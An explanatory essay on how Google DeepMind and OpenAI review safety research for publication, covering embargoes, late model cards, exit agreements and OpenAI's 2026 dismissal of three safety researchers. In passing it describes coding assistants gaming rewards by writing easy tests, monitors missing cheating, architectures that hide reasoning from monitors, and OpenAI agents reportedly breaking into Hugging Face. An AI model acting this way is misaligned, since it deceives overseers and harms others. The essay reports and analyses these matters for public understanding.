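Safety research could fall under the reported rules in several ways. A paper may describe a training method that makes Gemini better as well as safer, measure how often Gemini misbehaves, or report that a rival's safeguards fail. The imaginary paper about a monitor that misses cheating by a coding assistant would at least attract attention, because it exposes a weakness in a product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 before the end of the year, so a six-month embargo could hold back a warning for much of a model's time as the company's best.

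DeepMind's safety staff do publish, however. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah pointed to papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act stealthily. Another paper describes a way to train a model on a multi-step task without rewarding it for using early steps to set up a cheat. Normally, an assistant that writes both a program and its tests can learn to write easy tests, because a program that passes them earns a reward later. Under the new method, an overseer scores the tests when they are written, based on how good they look, and the later reward does not affect that score. Shah guessed that the method might even improve current models' overall performance, though it would need more human input. DeepMind published it despite this potential commercial value, which is evidence that the company does not keep every commercially useful safety technique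 to itself.

Shah also expected DeepMind to publish a paper before the interview came out on measuring how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing any of it down. That would have been hard to predict if every safety paper faced a long and uncertain wait. But a few published papers cannot show how many others the company delayed or blocked.

DeepMind's safety staff are not known to have publicly explained how the company clears their papers. Shah did say that some results take a long time to appear because a test can be good enough to guide a decision inside the company well before it is stable and well documented enough for a paper. When a paper appears a year after the work began, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the researchers were improving the test or waiting for permission.

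DeepMind left details out of its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro for similar reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the report gave no absolute figures for how persuasive the model was, and that DeepMind had relied on a second cybersecurity test without publishing its results. Shah said that a separate team handled persuasion and would probably publish a paper with more detail. He was confident that the cybersecurity test was reliable enough to rule out the danger level in question, but it was still partly under construction. If DeepMind published numbers and then changed the test, it would have to explain in the next report why the results were not comparable.

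The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a cynic would find this "awfully convenient", since the test was good enough to clear the model but not to appear in the report. Shah answered that independent checking would require at least the rigour of an academic paper, and often more. He thought outside auditors who can see individual test examples and DeepMind's grading would show far better than a published score whether the evidence supports the company's judgement.

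That is a reasonable argument for keeping unfinished tests out of a short report, but it makes publication review more important, because if the detailed evidence belongs in papers, delaying a paper delays that evidence. Shah wants to keep publishing papers "where we can", and technical readers have told him the papers are useful. He has also met policy specialists who praised the detail in DeepMind's safety reports but had not heard of the papers those reports cited. So even a paper that passes review quickly may not reach the people who rely on the shorter report.

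### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

One publicly documented delay at Google DeepMind involved a model card, which describes how a company built and tested a model, rather than a research paper. In March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" without a card. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report appeared in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

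At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations had helped test them. In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken part.

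DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the institute and other outside testers. The reply came five months after the release. It answered the legislators' question about the institute but did not explain why the card was late.

Google had said in May that it would publish a detailed report once the final version was fully available, so the dispute was partly about whether a preview counts as a release. The legislators asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. That definition better fits the purpose of a safety report, because people can misuse a model they have access to, whatever the company calls that version.

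No public evidence connects this delay to the embargo or the extra approvals, and pressure to launch quickly is at least as plausible a cause. Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies try to keep launch schedules as short as possible, and that DeepMind can rely on tests of an earlier model if it leaves a large enough safety margin. That could explain why full results were not ready in March, but not why DeepMind published no document at all. Shah also said the main purpose of DeepMind's safety reports is to record its formal decision that a model is safe to release. If the company had made that decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could have published a short statement on the first day.

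The timing seems to have improved since then. Wiblin recalled that the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro came out with the model, and Mowshowitz's complaints were about its contents. OpenAI also fell short in 2025, when it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

### Departures and contracts in 2026

Google DeepMind is not known to have changed its publication rules in 2026, but some people claimed that year that it was losing staff because of them. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical workers, calculated that in the third quarter of 2026 DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and engineers for each one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind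 a less attractive place to work.

The link between Google DeepMind's publication restrictions and the departures is weak. Five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on cash offers from rivals, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Of the people who left in the previous year, 21% went to Meta, which had reportedly tightened its own publication review in 2025. Those who went to Meta do not seem to have left mainly for freedom to publish.

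In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. A Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). That autonomy could cover choosing projects but not publishing the results.

Safety staff did gain a new outlet the next month, when Google set up the DeepMind Institute to publish essays on advanced AI, with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg as managing editor. Its first collection, described in Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, included an essay by Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan. They suggested limiting how much computation a model can do without producing readable reasoning, or requiring developers to show that less transparent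 models are just as easy to monitor. Either rule could restrict Google's own future models, so the company will publish some safety proposals that might work against its interests. But publishing a proposed rule is much less awkward for a company than publishing a measurement that shows its current product fails.

Employment contracts may also discourage former staff from talking about publication review. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just resigned, published a non-disparagement clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever" and makes no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. Some other British staff found the same clause in their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch had resigned over Google's military work, not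 publication review, but the clause would cover criticism of either.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that contracts for new employees no longer restrict criticism after they leave. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show a problem listed in the law, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A former employee describing a blocked paper on a serious danger might qualify, but one complaining about a six-month embargo or a softened abstract would probably have to rely on the executive's assurance.

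## OpenAI researchers who left over limits on what they could publish

Miles Brundage helped write OpenAI's rules on what its researchers could publish, and he left in October 2024 partly because he had come to find them too restrictive. He explained his decision in a blog post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He had worked at the company for more than six years and had led its policy research. In his last role there, he advised executives and the board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

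### Brundage's farewell post

Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He had not always agreed with the company's stance on publication review, but he thought it reasonable for companies to have some constraints, and he had worked on several versions of OpenAI's. He did not say which constraints he accepted or opposed, or what they had kept him from publishing.

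Brundage's description sounds more like delays in review than censorship. If lawyers, policy staff and communications staff can each ask for changes, a paper can stall even though none of them wants to block it. He also expected to share his findings at a different speed and from a different angle outside the industry, which suggests that OpenAI's process affected the timing and framing of his work as well as his choice of subjects.

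Publication review was only one of his reasons for leaving. He lacked time for some of the research he cared about, and he believed he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He also found it hard to be impartial about colleagues he worked with every day, and he knew people often dismissed warnings about rapid AI progress as hype when they came from a company selling AI. He could not say which reason mattered most. *End of an Era*, an article about his departure in the newsletter Obsolete, interprets the passage on publication review as a hint of larger frustrations. That may be right, but he doesn't say so in his post, and he recommends OpenAI as a place to work for most people who have the chance.

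OpenAI's leaders saw Brundage's post before he published it. He thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, among many others, for their input on earlier versions. Outsiders cannot tell what either man suggested. The post still says that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, so their input did not remove every awkward statement. Brundage added that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find that statement controversial. They might have found it harder to accept an example of a paper that reviewers had stopped.

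OpenAI offered to fund his next project, give him free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review the results before publication. He had not yet decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. The offer shows that OpenAI could tolerate unreviewed work from a researcher with special access to its models, provided he was no longer on its staff. One likely reason is that readers treat an employee's paper as the company's own position.

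Brundage later publicly accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its 2019 launch of GPT-2 (Nolan, March 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). But nobody has publicly identified a paper of his that OpenAI blocked, and his former teams published a good deal, including work on regulating frontier AI and several of OpenAI's first system cards. His post is strong evidence that an experienced insider found the process burdensome, but only weak evidence about what the process removed.

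### The economic research team

When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up his group. The company's economic research team, which had recently been part of it, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. A year later, a more specific complaint involved that team.

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two employees leaving the economics team, according to an excerpt of the story in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of the two employees, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research at OpenAI. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between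 rigorous analysis and working as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

That phrase comes from WIRED's paraphrase of the message, based on accounts from people familiar with it, so the words may not be Cunningham's. He declined to comment. eWeek's headline had him accusing OpenAI of silencing research, which is a stronger charge than "tension". A team can feel pressure to promote its employer and still publish honest work. WIRED's four sources may also have talked to one another about the matter, and none of them is known to have produced a paper that OpenAI held back.

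Kwon responded to the concerns in an internal memo, also reported by WIRED, arguing that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. It is fair to expect a company that sells a technology to do more about its harms than describe them. But reviewers could turn this expectation into a condition for publication. OpenAI would then hold a paper on job losses until it had a remedy to announce, and would probably hold the worst findings longest. Kwon's memo, as reported, set no such condition, though his argument resembles Jeff Dean's objection to "Stochastic Parrots" at Google.

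OpenAI replied publicly that it had widened the team's scope. eWeek reported that, according to a spokesperson, the research covered both emerging benefits and places where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise". That account does not contradict the four sources, because a growing team with a broader agenda can still become more cautious about one kind of result.

In January 2026 the Financial Times interviewed Chatterji and noted criticism from some academics that his department chose its research selectively and published work that favoured OpenAI's technology, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (2026). According to the Croatian news site tportal, Chatterji answered that OpenAI's economists were getting more reliable data over time and could study what was happening instead of relying on theory. Better data would make each study more trustworthy,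 but it would not resolve the complaint about selection, because a company with exclusive access to its data can still choose which results to publish.

### What the economists have published since

A report OpenAI released four months after WIRED's story is the best test of the allegation so far. In *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), OpenAI economist Alex Martin Richmond sorts more than 900 American occupations by how AI might affect them in the short term. The method is to assess how much of an occupation's work AI could do, then whether a person must still be involved, for example because the law requires a licensed professional or the work is physical, and finally whether lower prices would attract enough new customers to keep the same number of people employed.

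Legal work shows how the last two questions interact. Clients will still need a human lawyer to represent them, but the profession will need fewer lawyers if each can handle far more cases and cheaper advice brings in few new clients.

Richmond estimates that 18% of jobs face a relatively high short-term risk of automation and that another 24% "may see declining employment" even though people remain necessary. A further 12% could grow because of AI, and the other 46% will probably change less. The report's flowchart classifies the first two groups, which total 42% of jobs, as ones where AI is likely to reduce the number of workers needed. OpenAI's publication of these estimates shows that it does not hide all bad economic news.

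However, the finding is less damaging than a measurement of actual job losses would be. Richmond says the categories are not forecasts. Two of the three main inputs are judgements by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. To estimate demand, Richmond had the model predict how much more of an occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10%. The report calls these estimates rough indicators. It also compares the categories with ChatGPT usage data that outsiders cannot check.

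OpenAI's summary made the results sound better. The report's list of main findings says employment may decline in the 24% group, but *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's web page about the report, says those jobs are "likely to reorganize". The report also uses that label, and the web page says further down that some activities could require less labour. But someone who reads only its headline figures would not learn that almost a quarter of jobs are in occupations that may shrink. An article carried by Morningstar presented the study as pushing back against gloomier forecasts and said "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk of being eliminated in the near term.

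OpenAI published both wordings, so readers can compare them, which they usually cannot do when a company softens a draft.

According to the web page, unemployment since early 2024 has risen more in some occupations with little exposure to AI than in those the report classes as most at risk. That statistic could have helped OpenAI's case, but OpenAI warns that it does not prove AI has had no effect, since changes may show up first in hiring, wages or entry-level jobs. An author who cared only about advocacy would have been tempted to leave that warning out. However, OpenAI's website lists the page under "Global Affairs", along with its policy announcements. This is consistent with Cunningham's worry about advocacy but does not show that anyone altered the results.

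OpenAI's economists have kept publishing. *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* applied the framework to the European Union in June 2026. In September, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* described people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. A study with Upwork, a freelance marketplace, followed in November. Its web page, *Work at the Frontier*, emphasises shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

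This output supports OpenAI's claim that it expanded the research. It does not show whether the company became reluctant to publish on harms, because outsiders do not know which results the team left out or which studies it never started. The April report shows that any reluctance did not amount to a ban, and the report may have been a response to the criticism.

### How much this says about safety research

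Brundage studied policy, including the regulation of frontier AI, and Cunningham studied economics. Neither described a blocked paper on technical safety, such as a test of whether a model deceives its users. Brundage thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to benefit from moving outside the company.

The economics dispute still offers some evidence about OpenAI's motives. An estimate of job losses does not help attackers, so reviewers cannot restrict it on security grounds. If OpenAI did hold back economic findings because they were gloomy, it was willing to restrict research to protect its image or political position, and the same executives have similar interests when a safety paper embarrasses the company.

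But a company could also treat safety research and economic research differently. Safety research helps OpenAI's engineers fix its products, and publishing it can attract staff and reassure governments. A forecast of mass unemployment has few of these benefits and gives legislators a reason to restrict the whole industry. OpenAI might therefore be more open about safety than about economics. It might also do the opposite, because a measured failure in ChatGPT reflects badly on OpenAI in particular, while a forecast about jobs reflects on every AI developer.

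The economics case is therefore a reason to be somewhat more suspicious of how OpenAI reviews safety papers, but it doesn't show how often reviewers change them. Accounts from several former safety researchers would be more helpful, though for several years contracts discouraged people who left OpenAI from giving them.

### The exit agreements

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on 17 May 2024, made OpenAI's exit agreements public. They combined a non-disclosure agreement with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed.

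People who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, this equity was worth more than their salary. Silicon Valley companies often ask departing staff to keep secrets, but Piper reported that putting vested equity at risk was unusual.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He believed that refusing would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. If OpenAI kept that promise, Kokotajlo did not lose the equity, but he and other departing employees had to make their decisions believing that they would lose theirs if they refused.

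Altman said that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Documents leaked to Vox the following week made this harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers with clauses threatening former employees' equity. Altman's signature was on incorporation documents from April 2023 with several such clauses. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose any vested equity. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. If the executives signed these documents without reading them closely, as executives sometimes do, then nobody in charge was checking what OpenAI demanded of departing employees.

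The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days to sign long, complicated agreements and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee declined the first agreement, OpenAI told him he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale. Excluding someone could make his equity worthless to him for years, even though OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing away.

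OpenAI apologised and withdrew the terms within a week of the first story. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, said it would not cancel vested equity, and released former employees from existing non-disparagement promises unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. It did not immediately promise that critics could take part in every share sale, though a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. In June a group of whistleblowers went public with complaints that included OpenAI's use of restrictive non-disparagement agreements (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*).

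### What the agreements did to the public record

The exit agreements were separate from publication review, but they reduced what outsiders could learn about it. Suppose twenty researchers leave a company and ten of them believe reviewers spoiled their work. If nine of those ten sign a non-disparagement agreement and one refuses, the public hears one complaint. The other nineteen say nothing or something pleasant, so the critic's view looks eccentric even though half the group shares it.

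The terms also gave the people who knew the most the strongest reason to keep quiet. Someone who had spent years at OpenAI would usually have more equity than a recent arrival and would also have seen more papers go through review. Because signers could not mention the agreement, readers could not tell whether a former employee who kept quiet was content or bound by contract.

Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future AI systems, announced his departure in May 2024 with only the words "I resigned." He elaborated several days later, saying he was worried that OpenAI had moved away from a safety-focused culture. Fortune (2024) reported that August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo thought that people had individually given up, but most of those who left gave no detailed public account of why, so it is unclear how many, if any,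 left partly over limits on publication.

A polite farewell from those years was not necessarily a suppressed protest. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, left in the same week as Leike and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and he may have meant it. Although the agreements did not make former employees' praise false, they made it weaker evidence of what those employees thought.

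Brundage and Cunningham both left after May 2024, and departures from that period are easier to interpret. It was difficult for outsiders to verify that OpenAI had released all former employees from the agreement, however, because anyone it had missed could not complain without admitting that the agreement existed, which the agreement itself prohibited. The release also left former employees' duty of confidentiality in place. A researcher who leaves OpenAI on its revised standard terms can call publication review too strict, but would generally still need permission to share a draft as evidence.

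## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They deny sharing any secrets and believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

The dispute is mainly about conversations the three had with outside researchers. These touched on the design of OpenAI's models, which any check for trade secrets would cover. Such conversations can also shape a paper long before a reviewer sees a draft. None of the three is known to have complained that reviewers blocked a paper.

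### What the three worked on

Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their jobs in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Before joining OpenAI, they started a position paper on monitorability, meaning how far people or other software can follow a model's reasoning and actions. The paper argued that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

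At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in models of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, then the company's latest model. Balesni tested whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing.

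### From a leak inquiry to an open letter

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal story from late October, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, people at several AI companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

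By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, asking companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He also says he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

Korbak was dealing with Greenblatt for a different reason. OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. The two communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

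On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

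The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates them to the same day, but the letter says only that they happened the week before it came out. According to Common Dreams, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had accused the three researchers, in an announcement to staff, of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a milder public statement, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

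The three published their letter on 8 October, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they stood by the dismissals. They agreed that monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

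Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers. By December, OpenAI was not known to have published a reply or the findings of its investigation.

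California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November over its containment of experimental AI systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. The suit is not about the dismissals, but it could bring out internal documents about the summer's events.

### The two versions

OpenAI and the researchers have given their accounts in public posts and statements to journalists, including those in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

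| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | More than one violation of clear policies on sensitive information, and nothing to do with speaking out | Korbak blames his warnings about monitorability, and Balesni says they put safety above OpenAI's near-term interests |
| Explanation | The company generally keeps employment matters private | They never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled |
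| Contact with outsiders | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Use of Signal | The company had not approved it, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| An executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive |
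| State of the rules | Clear | OpenAI was still developing some policies during the Hugging Face investigation |

Some of these statements can be true together. OpenAI's public statements accuse the three of mishandling information, which is broader than leaking it. Balesni could have removed every secret from his proposal and still broken a rule by sending it through an unapproved app. But if that were all he had done, dismissing him would be harsh for a company whose research leaders say they are "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI says there was more, and told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not described that misconduct.

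If the disappearing messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether the researchers leaked information. A company could reasonably want a lasting record of its staff's conversations with an outside investigator, especially one examining a security failure. But it would need to tell staff in advance to keep that record, and OpenAI has not published any such instruction.

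Wang's case should be easier to settle. She says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the account. Her request to the IT department and her report to the executive should both have left dated records, and the email system may show how often she opened the executive's messages. OpenAI probably has all of this evidence.

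It is harder to tell whether the rules were clear, because OpenAI is not known to have published its detailed policies on handling sensitive information. Its policy on raising concerns lets staff go directly to regulators, but METR and Redwood are private organisations, so staff need OpenAI's permission to tell them anything confidential. Korbak and Balesni both say they had permission to talk to outsiders. The disagreement may therefore be about what that permission covered, including which subjects and apps.

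In its October agreement to give METR staff extensive access to its systems, Anthropic tells employees to share information except in certain categories, including "model architectures". If OpenAI gave Korbak a similar written list of forbidden subjects, producing it would strengthen the company's case considerably. If it gave him only a general duty to protect intellectual property, he had to guess what the company would later consider a violation.

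The evidence about OpenAI's motive is mixed. The three had pushed for outside oversight and opposed less transparent designs, and two had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. But hundreds of other employees signed the petition on pacing, and nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed any of them for it. The researchers also say that board members and executives had supported Balesni's work on monitorability.

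OpenAI could make its explanation more convincing by describing how it treated the other employees it questioned. If some of them also used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, those messages would look more like a pretext for the dismissals. The explanation would look much stronger if OpenAI dismissed only people who had ignored a specific warning.

The dismissals may also have resulted from a mistake. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni later said that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation by paranoid people who had slept too little after a difficult summer. Investigators under pressure to find a leaker could misread ordinary contacts as suspicious without wanting to silence anyone.

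### Why a model's design can be a safety finding

A model's architecture is its basic design, including how it passes information from one step of a calculation to the next. A company that finds a better architecture can build a stronger model, so it has a reason to keep the details from competitors. Those details can also determine how much of the model's reasoning a person can read.

A typical reasoning model calculates with long lists of numbers and periodically produces a word. It can refer back to the words it has written, much as a person uses notes. The model can do only a limited amount of calculation between words, so it usually needs these notes to solve a hard problem. A monitor can read the notes for signs of cheating.

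The Hans India reports that OpenAI's leak inquiry concerned a feature of Astra called "opaque recurrence". Recurrence is the general name for a loop in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself to do more work before writing anything. Such a model may solve harder problems while writing fewer notes, but the numbers it uses instead have no plain meaning to a human reader.

Pachocki called The Information's reporting "confused", so it may not describe Astra accurately. However, the drop in monitorability was no longer secret after 8 October, because the three researchers mentioned it in their letter. OpenAI's reply, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), also pointed readers to Astra's system card and the company's other publications on monitorability. OpenAI therefore allows some public discussion of the subject, but its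 staff have less freedom to discuss what in a model's design affects its monitorability.

Suppose the company with the imaginary coding assistant adopts a new architecture, and its monitor begins to miss 62% of the runs in which the assistant cheats, up from 31%. Publishing those two numbers would barely help a competitor build a better model, while publishing the full architecture would give away valuable engineering. It is harder to decide whether to publish a sentence saying that the new architecture caused the increase. Regulators would learn from it that the problem may persist in later models and that more training might not fix it, but competitors would also learn that the new kind of architecture works well enough to use in a product.

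A reviewer could remove that sentence on trade-secret grounds and leave every measurement in the paper. Readers would then know that the monitor had become worse, but not whether to expect the same from the next model.

Balesni's proposal faced a similar difficulty. Companies cannot agree to avoid a type of architecture unless they can describe it well enough to recognise it, and a company already developing one may reveal its plans by helping to write the description. After the leak, Pachocki warned that publicity could set off an industry-wide race to build models nobody can monitor. This is a safety argument for keeping a technique secret, but secrecy would also delay objections from outside the company.

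Confidential outside review could reduce the conflict, but companies are reluctant to share architectures even confidentially, as Anthropic's exclusion shows. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep intellectual property out of METR's investigation, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. An assessor who sees test results but not the architecture can confirm that a model has become harder to monitor, but may not be able to find out why.

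### Whether staff now share less

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid permitted speech because they fear punishment. The dismissals could have this effect even if the three researchers committed serious misconduct, because colleagues who don't know what the misconduct was may avoid anything that might resemble it. OpenAI's statement that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns therefore addresses the charge of retaliation but not the chilling effect.

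So far, the direct evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from the three researchers. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was happening. These are second-hand reports and predictions from people in a dispute with OpenAI. No current employee is publicly known to have described cancelling a meeting or dropping a paper because of the dismissals, though an employee who was afraid to speak would be unlikely to say so under their own name.

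OpenAI's research leaders replied that debates at the company happen every day and are often "highly critical", and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. However, the leaders can see the debates that take place but may not notice when someone decides to keep quiet. Their statement may still help employees, who can cite it if a manager objects to criticism.

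The House Democrats' letter includes an example of the kind of warning OpenAI could lose if employees were afraid to raise concerns, though it contains no new evidence of fear among staff. Citing The New York Times, the Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. The warning did not prevent the breach, but it gave executives a chance to act.

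Similar disputes arose at OpenAI in 2024. In April, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

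Korbak and his co-authors gave a different account from Kokotajlo's, writing that OpenAI staff could disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations until the week of the dismissals. The culture may have improved after 2024, or Kokotajlo may have been describing different teams. Either way, any fear in 2024 did not stop Balesni and others from arguing about model design two years later. Any new reluctance could also fade, particularly if OpenAI explains its rules.

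Publication records will eventually provide better evidence. A researcher could count the safety papers that OpenAI staff wrote with outsiders in the year before October 2026 and the year after, then compare the change with changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The count should leave out papers by the three dismissed researchers, since their departure alone could reduce the total. Papers from late 2026 would provide little evidence, because work on them had probably begun before the dismissals.

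An independent, anonymous survey could produce an answer sooner. It should ask about specific actions, such as whether an employee has, in the past three months, declined to meet an outside researcher or removed a finding from a draft, and why. OpenAI could also publish how many requests staff made to share material outside the company and what proportion it approved. But an increase in requests would be hard to interpret, because nervous employees may ask permission for conversations they once considered routine.

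The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and signed agreements with it and three other assessors on 16 November. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Nobody has shown that the dismissals caused the shortfall, and Glaese had wanted to limit METR's access before the dismissals.

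## What companies may remove from outside evaluators' reports

METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside organization that AI developers allow to test their models or inspect their records. It can often tell readers how a company's review affected its reports, which employees can seldom do for their own papers. Since 2025, many METR reports have included a note on what the company could cut or block.

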